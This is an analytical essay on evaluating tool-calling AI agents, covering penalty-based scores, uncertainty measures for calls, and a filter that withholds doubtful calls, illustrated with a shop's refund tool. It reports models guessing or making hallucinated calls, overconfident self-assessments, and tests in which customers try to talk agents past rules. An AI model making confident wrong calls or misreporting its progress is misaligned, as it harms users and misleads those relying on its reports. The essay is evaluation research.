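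Their Reliable Pass Rate is the share of tasks passed, minus the share that passed with the help of a hallucinated call. GPT-4o judges whether such a call affected the result. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use tools, passed 82.6% of the tasks by the usual measure but only 65.3% by this one. The metric is a better measurement than accuracy, but it barely changes the incentive to make doubtful calls. A pass that relied on a hallucinated call scores the same as a failure, and no task scores below zero, so a doubtful call that goes wrong still carries no penalty.

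Xu and colleagues also define a Benefit-cost Utility, which does subtract points:

```
utility = 20 for success
          − 1 for each unnecessary call (at most 10)
          − 10 for a hallucinated result
```

The formula is unclear about whether a task that passed by relying on a hallucinated call gains 10 points or loses 10, but only a loss of 10 fits the published averages. Llama 3.1 passed 68.5% of the first group of tasks cleanly, which added 13.7 points to its average. It passed another 14.5% by relying on hallucinated calls, which subtracted about 1.5 points, and unnecessary calls subtracted about 1.7. The result is 10.5, the figure in the paper, and the other models' averages match just as closely.

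On that reading, a tainted pass loses half as many points as a success gains, which corresponds to λ = 1/2 and a threshold of one third. But the penalty doesn't apply to tasks that fail outright. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer and then admits that it has failed, it loses at most one point, for an unnecessary call. Xu and colleagues worry mainly about users believing that a task has succeeded when it hasn't, so they deliberately rank an honest failure above a misleading success. That ranking makes sense for tools that look things up, but after a wrong refund the money is gone even if the agent admits the failure.

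A harsher design gives no credit for a task in which the agent did any damage. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 office tasks in simulated business software. An agent's score on a task is the share of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke a guardrail, which is a condition that held at the start and should still hold at the end.

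The threshold then depends on how many objectives the agent has already met. Suppose it has met four of five and is unsure of the last call, which will break a guardrail if it is wrong. Stopping earns 0.8. Making the call earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the agent should go ahead only if it is more than 80% sure. An agent that has met no objectives earns 0 by stopping, so it should always try. The rule therefore protects finished work well but does little to prevent a bad first call.

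### Keeping harm out of the average

All these scores let an agent make up for harm by getting more tasks right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to this and report safety separately. A language model reads the full record of each task and looks for violations of set constraints. Each task with a violation gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is

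$$1 - (\text{share of tasks with a violation}) \times (\text{average weight of those tasks})$$

They leave this number out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide a rare catastrophe. They recommend a hard constraint against any decline in safety, so that a hundred correct refunds couldn't make up for a deleted account.

The safety score is still an average, so a catastrophic violation in one task out of a hundred gives 0.99, the same as minor violations in four. With weights of 1 and 0.25, the worst error counts only four times as much as a minor one. For a shop, deleting a customer's account must be far more than four times as bad as looking up the wrong order.

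Rabanser and colleagues applied the score to 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The constraints covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and customers trying to persuade the model to bypass the rules. The newest models broke the constraints much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The trend is encouraging, but less so for the shop, because its most expensive everyday tool issues refunds.

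Separate numbers don't settle which agent to use. If one agent completes more tasks and another does less harm, somebody still has to decide how much harm to accept for each completed task. A single score at least makes that decision explicit in the value of λ.

### A penalty of one in public use

The best-known test that penalizes errors covers factual questions rather than tool calls. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tool and were told that declining was better than answering wrongly. The score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. This is the same as IDKS except for the factor of 100 and a category for partly right answers, which score zero.

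Penalizing wrong guesses changed the ranking. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first overall with 36% accuracy because it made fewer wrong guesses. Its score was only 4.8, and just three models scored above zero.

Models have improved a great deal since then. On the current version of the test, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between those two numbers means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Only about 21% of its answers weren't fully right, so when it couldn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. It leads because it knows so much, and it still guesses often. With a penalty of 9 in place of 1, the same answers would score about −29, well below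 a model that said nothing. (A model told about the higher penalty might of course answer less often.)

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate": of the responses that aren't fully correct, the share that are wrong answers. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8%. A model can score well by declining nearly every question, so the rate shouldn't be read alone. But a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy.

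It is unclear how far any of this applies to tool calls. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models which know less but also guess less may suit work with tools, since they would recognise when to look something up. That is plausible, but their test involves no tools. A model that recognises when it doesn't know a date may not notice when it has made up an order number.

### One penalty for every tool

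IDKS is the same whether an agent's 20 wrong calls were 20 bad lookups or 20 deleted accounts. Broecker and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of 1 is a simplification and say users can adjust it. But adjusting a single penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the shop needs different penalties for different calls.

The size of an argument can matter as much as the choice of tool. Suppose a correct refund saves the shop $5 of staff time, and a refund to the wrong person costs the amount refunded plus $5 to sort out. For a $40 refund, λ is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. For a $400 refund, λ is 81 and the threshold is nearly 0.99. Subramani and colleagues say in a footnote that the payoffs should ideally depend on both the call the agent chose and the one it should have chosen. For example, refunding $41 instead of $40 is a wrong call, but it costs only a dollar. The mathematics allows a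 separate penalty for each call, but BFCL doesn't contain the numbers needed to set them.

Kalai and colleagues regard penalties based on real harm as impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They prefer an arbitrary threshold stated openly in the test, arguing that developers would never agree on an unstated one. This is convincing for a public leaderboard but much less so for a shop, which knows what its refunds cost and doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The shop doesn't need an exact figure either. In the example of the two agents, B scores higher at any penalty above 2/3, so it is enough to know that a wrong refund does more than two thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

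Subramani and colleagues summarize their results by averaging scores over 999 evenly spaced thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999. Averaging still requires choosing how to weight the penalties, and even spacing is a rather severe choice. For an agent that runs every call, it amounts to an average penalty of about 6.5 per wrong call, and the ten strictest thresholds account for 45% of that. The full curve, with one score for each threshold, is more useful to a team that knows roughly which threshold suits its work.

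### What never acting is worth

An agent that never acts scores 0 on IDKS and ETCU whatever the penalty. Jackson and colleagues admit that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. Artificial Analysis's overall index rewards such a model even more. It gives up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate on this test, so a model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15. A model that answered every question would need to get half of them right to match that score.

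This isn't always a fault in the score. If a wrong call does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, agent A should be switched off, and a score of −1.00 correctly reflects that. But a customer who gets no refund and no explanation has also lost something, and a payoff of 0 for abstaining doesn't count that loss. A small penalty for each abstention would count it and would slightly lower the threshold. AGENTABSTAIN instead uses paired tasks, on which an agent that always refuses gets the lowest possible score.

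Jackson and colleagues found no model that stayed silent on every question, and even the most reticent attempted 42% of them. A filter, however, can block every call if it is set strictly enough. Suppose a filter blocks half of agent A's calls by coin toss. At λ = 9, this raises the score from −1.00 to about −0.50, even though the blocked calls are chosen at random, and blocking every call raises it to 0. The Java results are similar. The filter of Broecker and colleagues, using every feature they gave it, raised the Llama agent's score from −0.100 to −0.010, while blocking every call would have scored 0. When an agent's score starts below zero, an increase is evidence of a good filter only if the new score is above zero.

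## Signs of uncertainty that can be read before a call runs

An execution threshold requires an estimate of the chance that each call is right. Before a call runs, the software can base this estimate on what the model wrote, the probability of each token, and what the model writes if asked again. Researchers have built three families of uncertainty scores from this evidence, mostly for question answering, and then tried them on tool calls. Other scores use values inside the network, which requires deeper access to the model.

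### One call written several ways

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text.

For a tool call, that isn't quite the right quantity. These two lines make the same refund:

```
issue_refund(order_id="5512", amount=40.00)
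issue_refund(amount=40.00, order_id='5512')
```

If two ways of writing the same refund call have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the refund has a probability of 0.9, although neither version is above 0.5. A good score would ignore harmless uncertainty, such as which quotation marks to use or how to order the arguments, and respond only to harmful uncertainty, such as whether the order number ends in 12 or 21.

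Calls are easier to compare than sentences because a parser can detect that the two lines match, but it can't catch every equivalence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two different database queries may return the same result, and that the same call may return a different result after the data changes.

### Token probabilities from one generation

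The cheapest scores use only the call that the model has already written. Ye and colleagues generate it greedily, which means taking the most probable token at every position. They convert each token's probability $p_i$ into a negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p_i$, which is 0 for a certain token and grows as the token becomes less probable. For a call of $L$ tokens, there are three obvious ways to combine these numbers:

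$$\text{MAX} = \max_i(-\ln p_i) \qquad \text{AVG} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} -\ln p_i \qquad \text{G-NLL} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} -\ln p_i$$

G-NLL stands for greedy negative log-likelihood. Suppose the refund call has 20 tokens. Eighteen have a probability of almost 1, an opening quotation mark has 0.9, and a piece of the order number has 0.6.

| Score | Calculation | Value | Converted back to a probability |
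|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | −ln 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| AVG | (0.11 + 0.51) / 20 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| G-NLL | 0.11 + 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

AVG makes the call look almost certain because it averages the doubtful token with eighteen easy ones. In a call twice as long with the same two uncertain tokens, AVG would halve while the other scores stayed the same. G-NLL overstates the uncertainty because it includes the harmless doubt about the quotation mark.

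*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for scoring the single most probable output, and approximates that output with the greedy one, which takes little compute to generate. The method needs the probabilities of the generated tokens, which companies that sell access to the leading models tend not to disclose.

### Disagreement among sampled calls

Another approach is to put the same request to the model several times, letting the software pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Semantic entropy measures how much the resulting calls disagree. It sorts them into groups with the same meaning and computes

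$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{k} P(c_k)\,\ln P(c_k)$$

where $P(c_k)$ is the weight of group $k$. In the discrete version, the weight is the group's share of the samples. In the standard version, it is the combined probability of the calls in the group, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The score is 0 if every sample lands in one group, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if ten samples form ten groups of equal weight.

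If seven of ten sampled calls refund order 5512 and three refund order 5521, the discrete entropy is 0.61. If all ten refund order 5512, but six list the order number first and four list the amount first, the entropy should be 0. Grouping the calls by exact text gives 0.67 instead, so the harmless case looks more uncertain than the dangerous one.

In question answering, a second language model usually groups the sampled answers by judging whether two of them imply each other. This works badly for tool calls. On calls written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it gave an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.75 for plain text matching. Predictive entropy, a simpler related measure, skips the grouping and averages the per-token negative log-likelihood over all the samples.

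### Asking the model whether its call is right

The third family gets the model to assess its own call. For P(True), the software shows the model the request, the tools and the proposed call, and asks whether the call is right:

$$\text{P(True)} = P(\text{next token is "A"} \mid \text{request, tools, proposed call})$$

where "A" means true and "B" means false. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.62, the score is 0.62. Unlike the other scores, a higher value means less doubt.

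Ye and colleagues also show the model its ten sampled calls as "brainstormed ideas", along with a right and a wrong solution to a division problem as examples. In this form, P(True) takes more computation than semantic entropy because it needs the ten samples plus one more run of the model. One advantage of the prompt for the shop is that it tells the model a good answer should point out any missing parameter, and a missing parameter is the problem with the broken headphones.

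The model can also state its confidence as a number. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), an agent does this in the final field of every tool call. This method doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with closed models too.

### How well the scores rank calls

Ye and colleagues compared these scores on eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each BFCL request once with greedy decoding and ten times with random sampling. They used BFCL's structural check to label each greedy call as right or wrong, then measured how well each score separated the two. The figures are AUROC, averaged over the eight models.

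| Score | Simple | All answerable requests | Answerable plus Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| MAX | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| AVG | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy (exact text) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens in the call | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

An AUROC of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one about three times in four. This is far from reliable, but it is similar to what these methods achieve in question answering, and it is good enough to raise accuracy by several points if the software withholds the most uncertain calls.

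The middle column matters more than the first, because a filter will usually apply one threshold to every kind of request. A score can do worse on a mix of requests than on any one kind. AVG scored 0.76 on Simple and 0.72 on Parallel, but 0.71 on the two together, likely because a single uncertain token hardly changes the average of a long output containing several calls. The number of tokens did better than chance in this column, presumably because requests that need several calls produce longer outputs and more mistakes.

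For the last column, the researchers kept only the Irrelevance requests on which a model made a call, since a refusal contains no call to score. That left between 37 and 215 of the 240 requests, depending on the model, and all of those calls were wrong.

G-NLL's lead over sampling is less certain than it looks in the table. Ye and colleagues compared it, model by model, with an improved version of semantic entropy. G-NLL was ahead on all ten sets of requests, but the difference was statistically significant only on the two that included Irrelevance. On all answerable requests, the median lead was 0.02 (*p* = 0.31), so drawing ten samples appears to gain nothing there. Generating the samples for all eight models took three hours, compared with about 40 minutes for the greedy calls.

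All eight models are small and date from 2024 or 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the same order holds for the models companies now use for their most demanding agents.

### Why ten samples add so little

Sampling often does help in question answering. The difference seems to be that tool calls are more constrained. The request and the tool definitions supply most of the names and values, and the format determines much of the rest. Tokens in these calls had an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

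In the call with the unwanted `year=1882`, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave nearly every token a probability close to 1. The word `year` was one of the few exceptions, but it was still much more probable than any alternative, so all the samples contained the same mistake. They differed only in whether they used single or double quotation marks. Semantic entropy therefore detected no difference in meaning, while G-NLL at least reflected the lower probability of `year`.

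If a model includes a wrong argument with a probability of 0.95, the chance that all ten samples include it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. When they all include it, the samples agree completely and the entropy is 0. A score based directly on the model's probability captures the 0.95 from a single generation.

Not every request produces such uniform samples. The tool calls averaged 3.4 distinct groups, compared with 6.4 for the factual questions. Disagreement among the tool calls is therefore common enough to carry some information, but there is less of it than among the factual answers.

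### Adapting the scores to calls

Ye and colleagues tried to remove the harmless variation from both kinds of score. For semantic entropy, they grouped the samples by parsed structure, using the syntax trees that BFCL uses for marking, so the two ways of writing the $40 refund fall into one group. This raised the AUROC on all answerable requests from 0.72 to 0.74, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The typical model improved on nine of the ten sets of requests, but the gain was significant only on Parallel.

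For G-NLL, they counted only "semantically meaningful" tokens, those where a different choice could make the call wrong. These include tokens that determine whether to make a call, which function to use, which parameters to fill in and with what values, and where the list of arguments or calls ends. An equals sign doesn't count, and neither does the rest of a function's name once its beginning identifies the function. In the 20-token example, the quotation mark is excluded and G-NLL falls from 0.62 to 0.51. A short set of rules identifies the meaningful tokens from the call's syntax, without requiring the correct answer.

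This raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78, but the gain wasn't significant on any set of requests. On the full set of answerable requests, the median model didn't improve, so a few models must account for most of the rise. Eight models are also too few to detect a small effect, since a *p*-value below 0.01 requires all eight to change in the same direction.

Sampling can catch up with G-NLL on answerable requests, given a higher temperature or more samples. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5, which makes improbable tokens more frequent, brought the adapted semantic entropy to about 0.78 on all of these requests. Using 30 samples instead of ten brought it to about 0.77. It still trailed G-NLL when the requests included Irrelevance. The discrete version, which only counts samples, scored 0.74 with structural grouping, as high as the version that uses probabilities. This makes it useful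 for models that don't provide token probabilities.

### A different order when no tool fits

A newer comparison, *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026), got different results on which scores are best. It looked only at calls made when no available tool could serve the request. It tested 14 configurations of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models on BFCL, with each score's threshold set to block about 5% of the calls on requests that did need a tool.

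| Score | Unsuitable calls stopped | Needed calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the output | 41% | 7.5% |
| P(True) | 39% | 5.6% |
| G-NLL | 23% | 5.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 21% | 3.7% |

The average entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities spread over possible next tokens. Its lead is partly misleading, because it also blocked more needed calls than any other measure. P(True) and G-NLL are easier to compare because they blocked almost the same share of needed calls, and P(True) stopped far more of the unsuitable ones. Ye and colleagues, however, found that G-NLL did better than P(True) even with Irrelevance included.

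One study reports AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, while Malagnino and colleagues look at one strict setting. In eight of their 14 configurations, the model also wrote out some reasoning before the call. The entropy score covers that reasoning, but G-NLL covers only the call. If the reasoning settles on the wrong tool, the model may then write the call with little remaining uncertainty, which would hurt G-NLL most. This explanation is a guess, but the disagreement is a good reason to test several scores on an agent's own calls before choosing one.

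### Good ranking and good calibration

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the calls. The rule from the previous section, to run a call if its chance of being right exceeds τ, also requires the score to estimate that chance accurately. A score can rank calls well without giving accurate probabilities, and vice versa.

The estimator described earlier, which gives every call a 70% chance of being right, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. An estimator can also have a perfect AUROC and be poorly calibrated. For example, if it gives two correct refund calls a 99% chance of being right and two wrong ones 95%, its AUROC is 1, but none of the calls it rates at 95% are right. A threshold of 0.9 would let all four refunds through.

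Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. A team can use past calls with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts raw scores into realistic probabilities. As long as the curve always rises, the order of the calls stays the same, and so does the AUROC. However, no such curve can separate calls that have the same score. Ye and colleagues therefore treat ranking as the main test of a score and calibration as secondary.

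In their results, MAX had the best calibration of the four scores that yield probabilities, although G-NLL ranked calls better. The average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy was 0.075 for MAX and 0.147 for G-NLL. G-NLL underestimated accuracy, as expected from a score that also counts harmless variation, while AVG greatly overestimated it. Counting only meaningful tokens reduced the gap to 0.053 for MAX and 0.091 for G-NLL, which is the clearest benefit of that adaptation.

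Calls with P(True) scores around 0.2 were right about 75% of the time, compared with only about 63% for scores around 0.5 and about 90% for scores around 0.8. Because accuracy fell and then rose as the score increased, adjusting the scores with a curve that always rises can't correct the problem.

### Tasks of many steps

All of these results concern a single response to a single request. An agent that looks up an order, checks a policy and then issues a refund can go wrong at any step, and the chances of error are connected. Accurate confidence in each call therefore doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose each of two steps succeeds half the time, so that 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads,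 the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero.

They also tested agents' reports on their own progress. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore, two open models estimated their chance of success at every step. The researchers compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. The figures are AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones.

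| Score | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Stated chance, recalibrated | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Product of the confidence in each step | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Counting steps works because successful runs finish early. The product of step confidences may work partly for the same reason, since it shrinks with every step. Llama's forecasts were misleading because it tended to state higher chances of success in the runs that failed. Recalibrating them reduced the calibration error to less than 0.001, the lowest of the four scores, but only by giving nearly every run the same low chance.

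The forecasts also became too optimistic as the runs went on. Over the last ten steps, Qwen's stated chance of success was 42 percentage points too high on average and Llama's was 83 points too high. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was also overconfident on a set of 300 research questions, from the first step and more so later. On those questions, however, its forecasts ranked successes above failures better than the step count did.

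For a filter, confidence in the next action matters more than a forecast for the whole task. When the agents made their first mistake in ALFWorld, their average stated confidence in that action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. Llama's figure was about normal for it, since roughly 96% of its steps were right by the researchers' measure and its stated confidence was 11 to 13 points below the actual rate at the start and end of runs. Stated confidence was therefore of little use for spotting the first mistake. At most one in ten of the runs with a mistake went on to succeed.

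Sampling looks better in long tasks than in single calls. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on multi-turn BFCL tasks and on customer-service tasks from a successor to τ-bench. They ran each task once greedily and three more times with random sampling, then used the agreement between runs to predict whether the greedy run had succeeded. Agreement was often the best predictor, and the model's assessment of its own work was usually the best of those that needed little extra compute. No family of predictors was reliable for every model and task, and the margins of error were wide, typically about ±0.10. Sampling may do better here because runs have more places to diverge in a long task.

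A shop would struggle to use this. One of the best measures of agreement compares only which tools each run used, so refunds to orders 5512 and 5521 would count as the same. Repeating a whole task also repeats its actions. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but in the shop the customer would receive four refunds.

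## A filter trained on repeated calls

Writing the next call several times is harmless, unlike repeating a whole task, because the software doesn't have to run any of the copies. In the "I Don't Know" filter of Broecker and colleagues, the agent writes two to five calls for the same request, and a small classifier uses them to estimate whether the agent is reliable on that request. If the group looks too uncertain, the software runs nothing and replies "I don't know".

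The repeats can differ only if the software picks tokens partly at random. Broecker and colleagues used three small open models of similar size: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct. Phi normally picks the most probable token every time, which would make every repeat identical, so they ran it with Llama's sampling settings.

Those settings affect how often the repeated calls disagree. For Llama and Phi, the paper gives a temperature of 0.9 and a "top-p" of 0.6. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens that covers 60% of the probability, so a token that has at least 60% by itself is always chosen. In the earlier example, where a piece of the order number had a probability of 0.6, all five refunds would go to the same order. If the settings are as printed, the repeats disagree only where the model is very uncertain.

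### Turning a group of calls into numbers

Broecker and colleagues sort the classifier's inputs, or features, into three groups by how much access to the model they require. "Blackbox" features need only the text of the calls. An embedding model converts each call into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. "Graybox" features, such as the lowest token probability and the entropy, need the token probabilities. "Whitebox" features use the network's final hidden state, the internal values from which it computes its output, so they are available only to someone running the model on their own machines.

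The text and the hidden state both give one vector per call, and the filter measures how widely the vectors spread. One measure is semantic volume. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, treat each response as an arrow of length 1. Two arrows define a parallelogram and three define a slanted box, and the more the arrows point in different directions, the larger the box. With the vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the measure is

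$$\ln \det\left(V^\top V + \epsilon I\right)$$

The determinant of $V^\top V$ is the squared volume of the box. If two responses are identical the box is flat and its volume is zero, so Li and colleagues add a tiny number, $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$, along the diagonal to keep the logarithm finite. (They also compress the vectors first, which the example below leaves out.)

Suppose the shop's agent writes three refund calls, and any two that differ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction.

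| Three refund calls | Determinant | Semantic volume |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | −45 |
| Two identical, one different | 4 × 10⁻¹² | −26 |
| All different | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | −8 |

The measure depends mostly on the number of distinct texts. If the similarity of the odd call in the second row had been 0.5 instead of 0.99, the volume would have risen only from −26 to −23. This dependence hardly matters for free-form answers, which are seldom identical, but tool calls are often repeated exactly.

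Variation ratio, by contrast, depends on how much the responses differ. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) computes it as 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of responses. In the paper's worked example, two of three responses are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.69 to each, so the ratio is 1 − (1 + 0.69 + 0.69)/3, or 0.21. For the shop's group with one odd refund, it would be less than 0.01, because two calls that differ only in an order number are nearly the same text. It seems sensible to give the classifier both variation ratio and the earlier measure, which rises sharply at any difference.

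Both measures come from work on ordinary text. Li and colleagues tested theirs on 5,000 trivia answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where it had an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.74 for semantic entropy. They drew 20 responses per question and noted that drawing fewer might reduce accuracy. Broecker and colleagues draw at most five, which gives ten pairs to compare. With two calls there is only one pair, so the average, smallest and largest distances are equal.

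When every repeat is identical, the text vectors have zero spread, and so do the hidden states, because the same tokens after the same request produce the same internal values. Then only the token probabilities can distinguish a safe group from a risky one.

### Training the classifier

Broecker and colleagues cut the features down in two stages. They first discard any feature with little mutual information with the label, meaning that knowing the feature's value barely helps predict whether the group is right. scikit-learn's *Feature selection*, the guide to the software library they used, describes selection with tests like this, which score each feature separately, as a preprocessing step. Such tests can discard a feature that is useful only in combination with another. In the second stage, they train a model, drop the weakest features and train again.

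The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that is far smaller than a language model. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, learned from a random sample of the training data. The forest combines the trees' predictions into one score.

The forest learns from groups of calls with known outcomes. Broecker and colleagues started from the 1,000 items in four of BFCL's Python categories: Simple, Multiple, Parallel and Parallel Multiple. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the functions and expected calls for each item and had it write five new user questions that would lead to those calls. In the shop example, it might be given `issue_refund(order_id="5512", amount=40.00)` and write "Order 5512 turned up broken, please return my $40." Because the expected calls are already known, BFCL's structural check can mark the agent's calls without hand labeling.

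They also tried letting a model invent the question and the calls together, but the two often didn't match. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) had the same trouble. It used four models to generate questions and calls together, then checked the format, ran the calls and had another model judge whether the results fitted the question. Between 16% and 66% of the examples failed these checks, depending on the model that wrote them. Working backwards from a known answer takes less effort, but it requires a stock of good answers.

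Finally, Broecker and colleagues set the threshold to the single value that gives the highest IDKS (right calls minus wrong calls) across the training sets. The best threshold is somewhere between letting too many wrong calls through and blocking too many right ones. If the forest's probabilities were calibrated, they could use 0.5 without searching, because the penalty for a wrong call is 1.

They say they tuned the threshold on the training data to keep the test data out of the decision, and acknowledge that this risks overfitting. The risk is real because a random forest can fit its training examples almost perfectly, which makes it look more certain on them than it will on new requests. Tuning on a third set of questions, used for neither training nor testing, would have avoided both problems.

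### Results for the Llama agent

The paper gives a full table of scores only for Llama. Each column adds a kind of feature to those in the previous column, and the rows are sorted by final score, highest first.

| Test set | No filter | Text | + token probabilities | + hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| Simple Python | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
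| Parallel | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| APIGen | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Parallel Multiple | 0.320 | 0.465 | 0.505 | 0.490 |
| Simple JavaScript | 0.280 | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.380 |
| Irrelevance | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.217 | 0.229 |
| Simple Java | −0.100 | 0.050 | 0.000 | −0.010 |

The filter improved every score when it used all the features. A rise in IDKS is easier to judge as a number of requests. Blocking a wrong group adds a point and blocking a right group removes one, so multiplying the rise by the number of requests gives the number of wrong groups blocked minus the number of right groups blocked. On the 400 Simple Python requests, a rise of 0.033 means the filter blocked 13 more wrong groups than right ones. The next table gives this difference for every set, using the counts of Java and JavaScript requests in EvalScope's *bfcl v3*.

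| Test set | Requests | Wrong groups without the filter | Wrong minus right groups blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple | 200 | 30 | 12 |
| Simple Python | 400 | 58 | 13 |
| Parallel | 200 | 43 | 20 |
| APIGen | 10,000 | about 3,290 | about 1,990 |
| Parallel Multiple | 200 | 68 | 34 |
| Simple JavaScript | 50 | 18 | 5 |
| Irrelevance | 240 | 117 | 49 |
| Simple Java | 100 | 55 | 9 |

The last column also gives the minimum share of wrong groups that the filter blocked. It blocked at least 60% on APIGen, which is a good result, and at least 22% on Simple Python.

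Broecker and colleagues don't publish separate counts of the wrong and right groups that the filter rejected, so a wide range of outcomes fits the same score. The score of 13 on Simple Python could mean that the filter rejected 13 wrong groups and no right ones, or all 58 wrong groups and 45 right ones. A shop would welcome the first filter, but the second would turn away 13% of the requests that the agent had handled correctly. The missing counts also make it hard to tell how much of the gain is luck, because a split of 58 to 45 could be chance, while 13 to 0 can't plausibly be.

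### What each kind of feature adds

Using text features alone lowered the Simple Python score from 0.710 to 0.685, because the filter blocked ten more right groups than wrong ones. The single threshold probably explains some of this. Llama got a third of the Parallel Multiple groups wrong but only about 15% of the Simple Python ones, so a level of disagreement that usually means an error on Parallel Multiple may be only weak evidence of one on Simple Python.

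Token probabilities fixed that problem, and they helped most on Irrelevance, where the right response is to make no call. The gain there was 46 requests with token probabilities, compared with four with text features. One explanation is that when offered a function that doesn't fit, Llama tends to write much the same call every time. The text then shows little disagreement, but the probabilities may still show uncertainty. The training questions didn't include this type either, so the forest was applying what it had learned from requests that did need a call.

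The hidden state added almost nothing. It raised four of the eight scores and lowered the other four, and outside APIGen no change was larger than three requests. The unweighted average over the eight sets is 0.356 without a filter, 0.426 with text, 0.478 with token probabilities and 0.475 with everything. Broecker and colleagues say full access performs best, though they call its advantage modest. Based on these scores, a team that can get token probabilities has little reason to want more for this filter. Hidden states may still be useful in other filters, because this one uses only how much they vary between repeats and ignores what any one of them contains.

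Java was unusual because the score fell as features were added. Only the text version beat an agent that never acts, by five requests in a hundred. Broecker and colleagues attribute this to Llama being poor at Java, which left the filter no reliable signal to learn from.

### A strict definition of a right answer

In both training and testing, a group of calls counts as right only if every call in it is right. Broecker and colleagues adapted this rule from pass^k, Yao and colleagues' measure for repeated tasks. The rule is the most questionable choice in the design, because an agent in use makes one call, not five.

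If one of five refund calls in a group has the wrong order number, the group rule counts the whole group as wrong, so blocking it gains a point. But if the shop had run one of the five at random, that call would have been right four times out of five. The table compares the two ways of scoring, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong call in both.

| Right calls out of five | Effect of blocking, scored as a group | Effect of blocking, scored as one random call |
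|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | +1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.2 |
| 1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 |

In the rows with four and three right calls, the group score rewards a block that would have lost the shop points. The filter also finds these mixed groups most easily, because most of its features measure disagreement between calls. Some of the reported gain must therefore come from groups where a single call would probably have been right. The paper gives no breakdown showing how much.

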